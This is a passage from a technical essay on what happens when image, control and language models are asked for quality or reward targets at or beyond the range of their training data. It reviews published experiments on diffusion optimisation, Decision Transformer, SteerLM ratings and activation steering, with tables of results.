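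Anima keeps two sets of quality labels. Phrases from "worst quality" to "masterpiece" come from human scores, and score_1 to score_9 come from the Pony scorer. Users can combine the sets or leave out both. For Anima-Aesthetic, CircleStone Labs removed all the quality tags from the captions and relied on selecting the training pictures instead, so high quality is the default.

The developer of *AnimaYume*, a model built on Anima's base version, also left score tags out of the new training data and reports that the resulting model has no default style. Critics of the tags would predict this, but it is weak evidence for their view because the developer also changed the pictures and captions, and Anima's base version already had a plain, neutral style when users left out the quality tags.

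## Targets above the data where the true reward can be measured

Nobody can look up what a picture with a score of 11 should look like, but for some other tasks the result can be checked. When a model plays a video game or proposes a robot's body plan, a program can run the game or the robot and calculate the reward, which is the number the task assigns to the result. An experimenter can then set a target reward above every label in the training data and compare it with the reward earned, without relying on a scorer.

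As the target rises, the achieved reward may plateau, fall because the output no longer works (breakdown), or fall while surface markers keep growing (caricature). Breakdown and caricature look the same on a graph of reward alone, and most of these experiments measure little besides reward.

### What a higher target does to a diffusion model

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, analysed a diffusion model conditioned on a reward. Their method starts with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It fits a formula that predicts the reward, uses it to label the remaining examples, trains the diffusion model on the result and requests a target reward a. They measure the gap between a and the average true reward of the model's outputs.

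In the case they treat most fully, each example is a list of D numbers, but real examples all lie on a flat surface with only d dimensions, as product designs might if a few choices determined everything else. The reward on this surface is a weighted sum of the example's features. Off the surface, the example is not a workable design, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with its distance from the surface.

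With a higher target, the output must be better and also lie farther from the data, as a simplified version shows. Let the d features be independent and follow N(0, 1), and let the reward weights β have length 1. The rewards in the data then also follow N(0, 1), and a perfect model asked for a reward of a produces features with the average aβ. About one example in 740 exceeds a reward of 3, and about one in a billion exceeds 6.

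When the true reward can be measured, a target above the data doesn't by itself produce caricature. If β gives saturation a weight of 0.8 and composition a weight of 0.6, a target of 3 yields 2.4 for saturation and 1.8 for composition, while a target of 6 yields 4.8 and 3.6. Both double, so their proportion stays the same. The request fails only if the model makes errors or if the target exceeds the ceiling on real composition, which a bell curve doesn't have.

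Li and colleagues bound the gap by the sum of three errors:

gap ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃.

- E₁ comes from mistakes in the reward formula. It grows in proportion to a when a is large, and shrinks roughly as 1/√n₂, where n₂ is the number of labelled examples.
- E₂ comes from the diffusion model's mistakes on the surface. It is of the order of shift(a) · a · [(d²D + D²d)/n₁]^(1/6), where n₁ is the number of unlabelled examples and shift(a) measures how far the requested outputs lie from the data.
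- E₃ is the penalty for leaving the surface.

When the spread of the features is known, shift(a) is on the order of the larger of a and d. With d = 16, raising the target from 4 to 8 doubles E₂, but raising it from 20 to 40 quadruples E₂. Halving E₂ by adding data takes 64 times as many unlabelled examples.

E₃ also grows with the target. The model learns the surface only approximately, so its version is slightly tilted. A point ten times as far along the tilted surface is ten times as far from the real one.

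Once E₂ grows as the square of a, the reward guaranteed by the bound must eventually fall, because the request grows only in proportion to a. The bound contains unspecified constants, so it does not determine where the fall begins. It is also only a lower limit on the reward, and a real model might do much better. Li and colleagues prove a modest improvement. With a suitable target, enough unlabelled data and a negligible penalty, the generated examples will on average earn at least as much as the average labelled example, though the proof does not show that the model beats the best labelled example.

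One test of the theory used artificial designs with D = 64 and d = 16, and a reward that subtracted five times the squared distance from the surface. For small targets, the average reward rose almost as fast as the target. At higher targets, the average reward began to fall, its spread widened and the designs moved away from the surface.

This is breakdown, and it results partly from the penalty the experimenters chose. It could also involve something like caricature. If the weighted sum kept rising while the designs became unworkable, the model would be exaggerating what earned reward at the expense of validity. Li and colleagues plot the total reward, which combines the weighted sum with the penalty. A plot of the weighted sum alone would show whether it kept rising.

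### Pictures that grow more colourful

For their image experiment, Li and colleagues constructed the true reward themselves. They took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its last layer with random numbers, so that it gave each picture a single score. From inspecting high- and low-scoring pictures, they found that it seemed to give higher scores to colourful, vivid natural scenes than to dull, monochrome ones. They scored the CIFAR-10 photographs with this network, added a little noise and trained a second network, μ, to predict the scores. They then used μ to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5 towards a target y.

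At each step, the program adds a push of

(y − μ(x)) / σ² · ∇μ(x),

where ∇μ(x) is the change to the picture that raises the predicted reward fastest and 1/σ² is a strength setting. Suppose the prediction for the unfinished picture is 1 and the strength is 100. A target of 2 multiplies ∇μ(x) by 100, and a target of 10 multiplies it by 900. At that moment, asking for 10 has exactly the same effect as asking for 2 at nine times the strength. The difference is that the push towards 2 stops when the prediction reaches 2. In this method, a higher target is therefore also a form of amplification, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

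Li and colleagues generated 100 pictures from the prompt "A nice photo" for each combination of five targets (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) and five strengths from 25 to 400. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between it and the true reward. This resembles the extremal case of Goodhart's law, in which a relation that holds for ordinary values fails at extreme ones.

Li and colleagues fixed the strength at 100, kept the random noise the same, and generated pictures of a cat with a glass of water and an astronaut on horseback at targets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The layouts stayed similar, but the pictures became more colourful and vivid as the target rose, and their quality declined at the high end. They attribute the decline to excessive extrapolation but do not describe particular defects.

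Of the experiments with a known reward, this one comes closest to showing exaggerated markers, because colour increased while quality fell. But the reward favoured colour, so meeting a higher target also required more colour. The added colour counts as a surface marker only if the user wanted a good picture, which the reward did not measure. The researchers also judged the decline in quality by eye. The paper's main text does not give the highest reward among the training photographs, so it is unclear which targets were out of range. The method is close to the direct push on image scorers, which also spoiled pictures when Abud and colleagues compared it with IQA-Adapter.

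### A hopping robot asked for more than 320

The same researchers also tested control of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used Decision Diffuser, in which a diffusion model generates a sequence of movements for a target reward and a second network computes the actions needed to carry it out. They averaged the reward over ten episodes for each target. The reward the robot earned fell once the target passed 320.

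The theoretical maximum is 400, so a target above 400 is certainly out of range. A target of 320 is less certain, because the main text does not give the best reward in the data. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) report in *Decision Transformer* that half of this dataset comes from an expert controller and half from a middling one that scores about a third as much. They requested 3600 from the same robot, a target based on expert performance. If the scale that Li and colleagues used is a tenth of that, expert episodes earn about 360 and a target of 320 lies inside the observed range. This conversion is a guess, since Li and colleagues may have added up the rewards differently.

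If the guess is right, the fall began before the target exceeded the range of the data, as it did when Dufour and colleagues raised MIRO's aesthetic target. In either case, the result is best classed as plain breakdown. Li and colleagues report the robot's reward but not how it moved. To show caricature, an experimenter would have to find a feature that accompanied high rewards in training, such as longer hops, and show that it kept increasing as the reward fell.

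### Asking for the best value in the data

In *Diffusion Models for Black-Box Optimization*, Krishnamoorthy, Mashkaria and Grover (2023) looked for the most useful target. Their method, DDOM, trains a diffusion model on designs labelled with their measured values, giving more weight to the better ones. They first tried it on the Branin function, a standard test function defined on a rectangle, with three equally high peaks.

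Krishnamoorthy and colleagues first trained the model on points from all over the rectangle. The average value of its samples closely matched the target up to the highest value in the data, then dipped slightly for targets above that. They then removed the best tenth of the points and trained again. The new model proposed some points better than any it had seen, but both the average and the best of its 256 samples were still highest when the target equalled the highest value left in the data. Some of the improvement over the data may be due to random variation, because 256 samples with an average near the target will usually include some above it.

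The pattern was similar in a harder task, the search for materials that superconduct at high temperatures, where each material is described by 86 numbers. The average value of the proposals followed the target up to about the best value in the data. Beyond that, the main text still reports a fairly high correlation between target and result, while the appendix describes the values as tapering off. The result is closer to a plateau than to a collapse, but the two descriptions leave it somewhat unclear how flat the plateau is.

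Krishnamoorthy and colleagues therefore set the target to the best value in the data and relied on guidance to exceed it. Their setting corresponds to w = 3. At w = 1, the model did very poorly on the superconductor task. In the table, 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest values in a larger collection that was not used to train the model. The last column shows a common alternative, which adjusts a design directly to raise the value that a trained network predicts for it.

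| Task | Best in training data | DDOM, best of 256 | Direct push on a predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA binding, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
| DNA binding, 10 letters | 0.467 | 0.688 | 0.659 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.560 | 0.504 |
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.957 | 0.340 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.926 | 0.906 |
| Drug properties | 0.605 | 0.633 | 0.647 |

DDOM beat the best training example on every task in this table. The drug result is doubtful, because in a second table in the same paper, which uses unconverted units, the best training example scores 443,000 and DDOM scores 387,950. The other five gains are real by the benchmark's measure, and DDOM achieved them with a target inside the observed range and moderate amplification. The direct push did about as well on several tasks, but on the ant task it scored far below its training data.

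So amplification can improve substance when the label measures it. But each design receives only one number, so these results cannot rule out side effects. For example, a superconductor that nobody could manufacture would score as well as a practical one.

### Seaquest, with and without a target

The usual counter-example is Decision Transformer, a game-playing model that works like a language model but reads a sequence of game states, actions and remaining rewards instead of words. The user requests a total reward at the start. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned, so a request for 100 becomes 90 after a gain of 10. The model predicts the action that a player who went on to earn the remaining amount would have taken.

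Chen and colleagues asked the model for a wide range of scores. On some Atari games, including Seaquest, they asked for more than the best training episode had earned, and they concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate. Their main Seaquest test used a target of 1450, about five times the best training episode's score, and the model scored 1129. If these figures are on the same scale, the model scored nearly four times as much as the best episode in its data.

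Chen and colleagues also trained a version of the network that received no target and only imitated the recorded play. The Seaquest result looks less impressive compared with that version's score. Each score is the average of three training runs, followed by the variation between runs.

| Game | Target, relative to best training episode | Score with target | Score without target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
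| Breakout | 90, about equal | 76.9 ± 27.3 | 40.9 ± 17.3 |
| Pong | 20, about equal | 17.1 ± 2.9 | 9.7 ± 7.2 |
| Seaquest | 1450, about five times | 1129 ± 189 | 969 ± 134 |
| Qbert | 2500, about five times | 2216 ± 1524 | 2464 ± 1948 |

On Seaquest, the network without a target scored 969, which would be more than three times the best episode it imitated. Plain imitation seems unlikely to achieve that, so the target and the score may be on different scales. If they are, the figures do not show whether the model beat its best training episode. The advantage of having a target is also smaller than the variation between runs. On Qbert, the only other game with a target far above the data, the network did slightly better without one. The gains from having a target were clearer on Breakout and Pong, where the target was about equal to the best training episode.

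The network's design may explain why such a high request did no harm. In the Atari version, each target passes through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the network multiplies the target by 0.01, a request for 290 becomes 0.994 and a request for 1450 becomes almost exactly 1, so the two are nearly identical after this step. The learned multiplier could be very different, but a high enough request always reaches this limit, much as layer normalisation limits the quality tokens in IQA-Adapter.

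The Seaquest results are therefore weak evidence that an out-of-range target improves play, and somewhat better evidence that such a target doesn't necessarily ruin it. They show no sign of exaggerated markers. A professional player scores about 42,000, so neither version of the network played well.

### How a model can beat every run in its data

In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show theoretically that two rules for keeping requests similar to those in the training data also prevent this kind of model from doing better than the best run in that data. At least one recorded run must have been able to earn the reward first requested, and the program must reduce each later request by exactly the reward just received.

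Suppose two recorded runs pass through the same halfway point. Run A earns 60 before it and 20 after it, for a total of 80. Run B earns 15 and then 60, for a total of 75. The best route takes A's first half and B's second half and earns 120. A model asked for 80 follows A and earns 60. It is then asked for the remaining 20, so it also copies A's poor second half.

Liu and colleagues drop the second rule. At every step, their program requests the largest remaining reward that any recorded run obtained from the current state. In the example, it requests 80 at the start and 60 at the halfway point, and the player earns 120. This is more than any run in the data earned, although each request matches what some run achieved from that point.

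An initial request for 120 might also work. If the network treats 120 as it treats 80, it takes A's first half. Subtracting 60 then leaves a request for 60, and the network takes B's second half. An out-of-range target can thus succeed when it keeps later requests high, but only if the network responds sensibly to a number it has never seen.

One of the earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues fits this account. They trained a network on 1,000 random walks through a small graph and used it to find short routes. The network predicted which rewards were achievable at each step, and the program favoured the higher ones, so the requests did not have to follow the subtraction rule. The routes were nearly as short as possible, and about 16 per cent were new, made from pieces of different walks.

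Many models barely respond to the requested score, which would also produce a plateau. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, compared requested and achieved scores across nine robot-control datasets, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Decision Transformer missed the requested score by about 21 points (root mean square). On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, several models behaved much the same whatever reward was requested.

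Yang and Zhang added a second network that estimates the future reward of each action. During training, they penalised the model whenever a higher request led to an action with a lower estimate. They also trained the second network on the actions the model chose when they raised its requests by a fixed amount. Under their assumptions, if the raised requests exceed every reward in the data, this process converges to the best behaviour the data can support. Larger increases generally improved the model's score on HalfCheetah, but Yang and Zhang kept them moderate because very large ones could make training unstable.

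Their method reduced the typical error to 9 points. On the HalfCheetah data from a middling controller, it scored 65.3, compared with 42.6 for Decision Transformer. Higher targets made the robot run faster. HalfCheetah's reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so the higher targets increased what the reward measures, not just something that accompanies it. But the improvement depends on the second network's estimates as well as the target.

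### When a high reward was partly luck

A high request can lower the average reward even if the model predicts perfectly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, first analysed the case where each attempt either succeeds or fails and the model imitates the successful ones. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of an action is its old probability multiplied by

(success rate after this action) / (average success rate).

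Russo proved that exact conditioning of this kind never makes performance worse, but it may hardly improve performance. If two equally common actions succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, imitating the successes raises the overall rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent, a hundredth of the possible gain.

The guarantee fails when success means passing a threshold but the user cares about the average. Russo's example has 100 options with rewards between 0 and 1. One reliably gives about 0.9. The other 99 are gambles that average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. Moderately high thresholds favour the reliable option, while very high ones favour the gambles. The following figures simplify the example by giving all 99 gambles the same typical distribution.

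| Condition | Reliable option passes | Each gamble passes | Average reward of the resulting choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 0.504 |
| Reward above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 0.512 |
| Reward above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.501 |

With the threshold at 0.99, the model imitates options that usually give mediocre rewards and occasionally give very high ones. It copies the choices that led to the highest rewards, but those rewards also depended on luck, which it cannot reproduce. This is neither breakdown nor caricature in the sense of an exaggerated marker, because every reward lies inside the observed range and the model makes no errors.

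Luck of this kind should matter little for the labels behind MIRO or Pony Diffusion, since a scoring program gives the same picture the same score every time. Human ratings vary more. An answer that divides readers will sometimes get the top rating from an enthusiastic one, while a solid answer may rarely get it from anyone. A model asked for the top rating would then favour divisive answers, even if most readers preferred solid ones.

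## Language models asked for top-rated text

Length is the obvious candidate for a language model to exaggerate in place of colour saturation, because readers often prefer a fuller answer and a reply can always get longer. A user can request highly rated text by specifying a rating that the model saw in training, amplifying the effect of a condition, or describing excellent work in the prompt. Trained ratings are the closest match to the quality labels of the image models, and one set includes a separate rating for wordiness.

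### How SteerLM learns from ratings

SteerLM is a method from the chip company NVIDIA for training a language model to write replies with requested ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, describe four steps:

1. Developers train a rating model on replies that people have rated.
2. The rating model rates every reply in a larger collection.
3. Developers train the language model on that collection, supplying each reply's ratings as an input, so that the model learns which replies go with which ratings.
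4. Developers can then sample new replies from the model, rate them and train on them as well. Wang and colleagues left this step out because it gained them little.

The HelpSteer dataset contains 37,120 replies that about 200 people in the United States rated from 0 to 4 on five scales. Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the reply. Correctness covers factual accuracy and whether the reply includes everything the prompt asked for. Coherence means the reply is clear and doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Complexity runs from words a child would understand to the vocabulary of an expert, and verbosity runs from terse to wordy.

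Because verbosity has its own label, an experimenter can ask for helpfulness 4 while holding verbosity fixed. If the replies still improve, the improvement doesn't depend on extra length. Raising only the verbosity label shows the effect of length without a request for better work. None of the image models had an equivalent control for saturation.

### What accompanies helpfulness

Length is a weak marker in these ratings. The table gives correlations with helpfulness in HelpSteer and in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a later collection with replies from newer models and at least three raters for each reply.

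| Feature of the reply | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Number of characters | 0.20 | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.26 means that verbosity accounts for about 6.5 per cent of the variation in helpfulness. In HelpSteer2 it accounts for less than half a per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the later raters less. But the replies had also grown, from an average of 497 characters to 1,493, and extra length may stop helping once most replies are full enough. A correlation measures only how well a straight line fits, so it could also be near zero if raters liked medium-length replies best.

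If verbosity rises roughly linearly with helpfulness, a HelpSteer reply rated 4 for helpfulness has an expected verbosity of 1.8, compared with an average of 1.5 across all replies. In HelpSteer2, the figures are 2.04 and 2.00. A model that copied these data would therefore write only a slightly longer reply when asked for the most helpful one.

### Asking for 4 on every scale

In the 2023 experiments, Wang and colleagues asked for 4 on all the scales except creativity, humour and toxicity, which they set to 0. Those three scales, and a fourth for quality, came from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The language model's training text also came from Open Assistant.

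Each 4 is within the observed range, but the combination is unusual. In HelpSteer, a verbosity of 4 is 2.7 standard deviations above the average and a complexity of 4 is 3.1 above, while the most helpful replies have an expected verbosity of only 1.8 and an expected complexity of only 1.7. A request can be within range on every scale and still match few or no training replies. The rating model may also give fewer 4s than people do, because a model trained to predict noisy ratings tends to predict values closer to the average. This combination is the closest the experiment comes to an out-of-range target.

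Asking for top ratings still improved the model. In the table, GPT-4 grades replies to the MT Bench questions from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA measures how much probability the model gives to the true answers in a given set, so a longer reply cannot raise the score directly. Reading grade estimates the school year a text suits.

| Ratings used as labels | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | Reading grade | Characters |
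| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.29 | 0.493 | 7.9 | 604 |
| Open Assistant's only | 6.90 | 0.539 | 7.9 | 825 |
| All | 7.54 | 0.561 | 8.7 | 1,193 |
| All except verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 8.3 | 1,022 |
| All except helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 8.6 | 1,086 |
| All except correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 9.0 | 1,175 |

Replies doubled in length, but the TruthfulQA score also rose, so this is improvement rather than caricature. Human judgments give this some support. Twelve volunteers ranked replies without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred SteerLM's to those of Meta's Llama 2 Chat in 57.5 per cent of comparisons, even though the latter's were longer. The volunteers did not see replies from the version trained without ratings, so their judgments don't isolate the effect of the request.

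The table also shows that replies generated without a verbosity label were still 418 characters longer than those of the model with no labels, which is 71 per cent of the full increase. With only the Open Assistant ratings, where quality was the one scale set high, replies were 37 per cent longer. Requests for good text therefore seem to bring longer replies even when nobody asks for length, and by more than the HelpSteer correlations would suggest. This may be partly because longer replies are more often the better ones in Open Assistant than in HelpSteer. TruthfulQA scores also improved, so the longer replies may simply have been more complete.

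When Wang and colleagues raised only the verbosity label, replies lengthened from 422 to 1,125 characters. They measured only length in this demonstration. Scoring the replies for accuracy at each setting would have shown how much length alone contributes to accuracy.

### When moderate verbosity works better

For the next version, Wang and colleagues kept helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and found that setting complexity and verbosity to 2 gave better replies than setting both to 4. They attribute this to the HelpSteer2 replies being longer and more complex, but report no scores for the comparison.

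The ratings may explain why 2 was a good choice. HelpSteer2 replies with a helpfulness of 4 should average 2.0 for verbosity and 1.8 for complexity. A setting of 4 on those scales is 2.6 and 3.3 standard deviations above average, and almost no replies that raters found helpful scored that high. The better setting of 2 therefore matches the verbosity and complexity of helpful replies in the data, while 4 exaggerates them. But here the user requested the exaggeration by asking for wordy text.

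With the moderate settings, the benefit of requesting top ratings depended heavily on the training text. The next table adds two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, in which a model judge compares replies. AlpacaEval's length-controlled score corrects for the advantage longer replies tend to have, and Arena Hard consists largely of difficult coding problems. Daring Anteater contains conversations written mostly by strong language models.

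| Training text and method | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | Characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open Assistant, no ratings | 6.75 | 0.514 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 676 |
| Open Assistant, SteerLM | 7.44 | 0.571 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 1,001 |
| Daring Anteater, no ratings | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| Daring Anteater, SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| Daring Anteater, SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 | 1,472 |

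On Open Assistant, whose replies vary widely in quality, SteerLM improved every score, including the one that corrects for length. On Daring Anteater, only the MT Bench score improved, while the others barely moved or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench to choose which training checkpoint to keep.

The rule Russo applied to successful actions explains the difference. Conditioning on a rating of 4 multiplies a reply's probability by its chance of earning a 4, divided by the share of all replies that earn one. If 80 per cent of training replies earn a 4, a reply can become at most 1.25 times as probable. If only 1 per cent do, it can become up to 100 times as probable. Asking for the top rating therefore has little effect on which replies the model gives when most of the training text is already good.

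Rating verbosity separately does not prevent every failure. Wang and colleagues also trained the Daring Anteater model by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to earn a higher score. The score they used combined helpfulness, correctness and coherence and gave no weight to verbosity or complexity. Replies stayed about the same length, at 1,497 characters, but the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 0.603 to 0.563. They suspect the score fell because the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions.

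### A target with no rating above 4

Ordinary SteerLM training does not check whether a reply earns the ratings that the user requested. SteerLM 2.0 adds such a check. For a prompt x and requested ratings a, it aims at

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) · P(y | x),

where P(y | x) comes from a model that uses no ratings and P(a | x, y) from the rating model. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies to each of 20,000 prompts from the original SteerLM model. They gave each reply the weight

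P(a | x, y) · P(y | x) / Q(y | a, x),

where Q is the probability that the sampling model gave it. The division corrects for replies that the sampling model writes too often. They then trained the model to match these weights, and repeated the process once.

The rating model predicts a single number, and a bell-like curve called a beta distribution converts it into a probability for each whole rating. If the five ratings divide the scale into equal fifths, a reply with a predicted rating of 2 has a 0.06 per cent chance of counting as a 4. The chance is 31 per cent for a predicted rating of 3 and 96 per cent for 3.67.

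Improving a reply from 3 to 3.67 therefore makes it about three times as probable, but further improvement hardly matters because the probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. Once the rating model is nearly certain, adding more of the features that raised its rating brings no further reward. A request for 5 has no meaning in this scheme, much as MIRO has no bin above its top one.

### A SteerLM version that drifted

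Asking for the top rating worked less well for Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024). In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, they compared their own version of SteerLM with ALT, a method that states the wanted quality in words. GPT-3.5 sorted replies into four categories, from "Harmful" to "Harmless and very helpful". ALT used the category names as labels, while the SteerLM version used numbers, such as "harmful:0,helpful:2" for the best category. Both methods started from the same small language model and went through 20 rounds. In each round, the model wrote new replies, GPT-3.5 sorted them, and the model trained on the sorted replies. From the second round on, the researchers always asked for the best category.

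The SteerLM version ended with what Abadal Lloret and colleagues call a very large perplexity, which they interpret as a sign that the model had drifted far from its starting point. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. High perplexity does not make a reply bad, since the replies that people had preferred in the original data had a perplexity of about 190, meaning that each token was on average as hard to predict as a choice among 190 equally likely ones.

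The categories are better evidence. The numerical version did not increase the share of replies in either helpful category, and it became less harmful partly because it refused to answer or answered something else. When the labels were written in words, the share of very helpful replies rose by 49 per cent. In one printed sample, a user wants to play a prank with a sister's shampoo, and the SteerLM version replies three times that the sister is not a person currently living in the world. Such repetition usually makes text easier to predict, so it does not explain the high perplexity.

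Replies from the numerical version averaged about 160 tokens, compared with 120 for ALT, so they grew longer without becoming more helpful. They also became less relevant, which looks more like breakdown than caricature. The result is weak evidence against the original method, which uses a rating model trained on human ratings, more scales and a single large round of training. Both versions here went through the same 20 rounds, so repeated training alone can't explain the drift. The numerical label may have been harder for a small model to learn from.

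### Amplifying a condition one token at a time

Guidance on text applies the formula used for pictures to next-token probabilities. Suppose that a top rating raises the probability of the word "profound" from 0.001 to 0.004, a factor of 4. At w = 3, guidance cubes that factor, so the word's weight before rescaling is 0.001 × 4³ = 0.064, which is 16 times its value at w = 1.

Guidance can also improve substance, provided that the label makes correct content more likely. Suppose a model choosing between a right and a wrong digit picks the right one 60 per cent of the time without a label. If the label raises this to 70 per cent, guidance at w = 3 raises it to 85 per cent. But if the wrong digit is slightly more common in highly rated texts than in others, and the label lowers the figure to 55 per cent, the same guidance lowers it to 45 per cent.

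The program makes this adjustment at each token separately, so the finished text does not follow the density that guidance would give over whole replies. Rescaling the probabilities at each token divides them by a factor of at least 1, which is largest where the label changes the predictions most. Token-by-token guidance therefore gives too little probability to openings that lead to passages where the label changes the predictions a lot. There is a similar mismatch between the output of image samplers and the density that guidance is meant to produce.

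A related method changes the model's word representations. A language model scores each token v by combining a list of numbers for the text so far, c, with a list for the token, e_v, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(c · e_v). Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, learned a matrix W from examples of a style and replaced e_v with

e_v + εWe_v.

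This adds ε(c · We_v) to the token's score, so doubling the strength ε squares the factor by which the method favours one token over another.

Han and colleagues used this method, LM-Steer, at eight strengths to make GPT-2 less toxic. The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and an automatic scorer rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. The toxicity column shows the average of each prompt's worst rating, and the last column measures variety.

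| Strength, in multiples of the base value | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 0.527 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.542 | 24.2 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.473 | 24.5 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.393 | 25.4 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.343 | 27.5 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.306 | 31.3 | 0.81 |

Beyond the base strength, each further increase tended to lower toxicity less and raise perplexity more. Going from 1 to 2 lowered toxicity by 0.069 and added 0.3 to perplexity, while going from 7 to 8 lowered it by 0.014 and added 2.2. Han and colleagues settled on a strength of 5, at which student readers found the steered text about as fluent as GPT-2's own.

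Examples in the same paper suggest what goes wrong. Without steering, one continuation was a harmless sentence about improving a car engine. At a steering strength of 3, it became the question "What's on your mind?" written twice, and at 5 it became repetitive text about what people watch on Netflix. The steered sentences say less than the original, but a toxicity score can't detect this because they are just as inoffensive.

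### Repetition that passes for fluency

Steering can also act on a model's internal activity. The experimenter averages the activity for texts with an attribute and for texts without it, then adds a multiple of the difference while the model writes. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tried this on diffusion language models, which start with masked or scrambled text and gradually fill in all positions instead of writing from left to right. They steered for sentiment, topic and style, separately and in combination, so their results concern amplification in general, not requests for quality.

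The table shows averages over four attribute combinations for two of Zhou and colleagues' models. Attribute confidence comes from programs that recognise the attributes, and a language model scored fluency from 1 to 5. They chose the strength that gave the highest confidence within limits on how far the text could deteriorate.

| Model and method | Attribute confidence | Perplexity | Judged fluency |
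| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA, no steering | 35.1 | 7.1 | 3.56 |
| LLaDA, instruction in the prompt | 57.0 | 8.2 | 3.19 |
| LLaDA, constant steering | 84.1 | 5.3 | 2.20 |
| DREAM, no steering | 30.8 | 8.6 | 3.75 |
| DREAM, instruction in the prompt | 53.5 | 8.8 | 3.41 |
| DREAM, constant steering | 95.3 | 63.6 | 1.69 |

On DREAM, the attributes grew stronger while both measures of quality worsened. On LLaDA, fluency fell sharply but perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3. Zhou and colleagues explain that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, and repeated text is easy to predict.

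Low perplexity can be a misleading sign of coherence. Suppose that each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 1 in 50, which gives a perplexity of 50. If the model writes the sentence nine more times and each repeated token has a probability of 0.95, the perplexity of the whole passage is about 1.5. The repetitive passage therefore scores far better than the original sentence. Wang and colleagues took the low perplexity of SteerLM's replies in the 2023 experiment as a sign of coherence, but that interpretation needs support from readers' judgments.

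The model judge did not make this error, but it is an imperfect substitute for people. Its fluency judgements matched the human consensus 73 per cent of the time, and most disagreements were over middling texts.

Checks for the attribute itself can fail in the same way. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues steered a model to obey its developer's instructions when a user's contradicted them, for example by answering in a numbered list instead of a bulleted one. At one setting, an automatic checker marked 27.6 per cent of replies as obeying the developer, about twice the normal rate, but 98.3 per cent of the replies were repetition loops. After they excluded broken replies, their best method still raised obedience from 13 to 53 per cent at a steering strength of 7, and repetition became severe at 10. When an attribute's measured rate keeps rising as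 the text degrades, part of the rise may therefore be checker error.

Some of the damage comes from how programs apply steering. Zhou and colleagues found that attributes form at different stages of writing. In the model MDLM, half of the topic signal appeared in the first 2 per cent of the steps, but half of the sentiment signal took 23 per cent. Concentrating the steering on the steps where each attribute formed lowered MDLM's perplexity from 86 to 60 for single attributes, with almost the same attribute confidence. Better procedures have similarly reduced oversaturation in images while keeping most of the desired effect.

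### Asking in words

An instruction such as "write as the world's leading expert" adds a condition without amplifying it, and its effect can be mild. In the steering experiment, instructions to LLaDA and DREAM produced much less of the requested style than steering did, but kept most of the fluency.

The effect of a word of praise depends on what it accompanied in training, as with "masterpiece" in image captions. Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested three kinds of label on summaries of Reddit posts. A model wrote 96 summaries of each post, and a scorer trained on human preferences sorted them into fifths. Quark, an earlier method, labels each fifth with a token that has no prior meaning. Their method, ALT, used the words "Excellent", "Good", "Mediocre", "Bad" and "Horrible" instead. In a third version, GPT-3.5 wrote a comment of up to ten words on each summary, such as praise for its accuracy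 and coverage, and the researchers asked for summaries with the best kind of comment.

PPO, the comparison method, uses reinforcement learning to raise the same scorer's rating. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred a method's summary to PPO's.

| Summaries | Scorer's rating | Average length | Preferred to PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 2.89 | 31 | – |
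| Human-written | 2.89 | 33 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 68 | – |
| Invented token for the top fifth | 3.52 | 49 | 36% |
| "Excellent" | 3.58 | 46 | 50% |
| Free praise | 2.82 | 33 | 33% |

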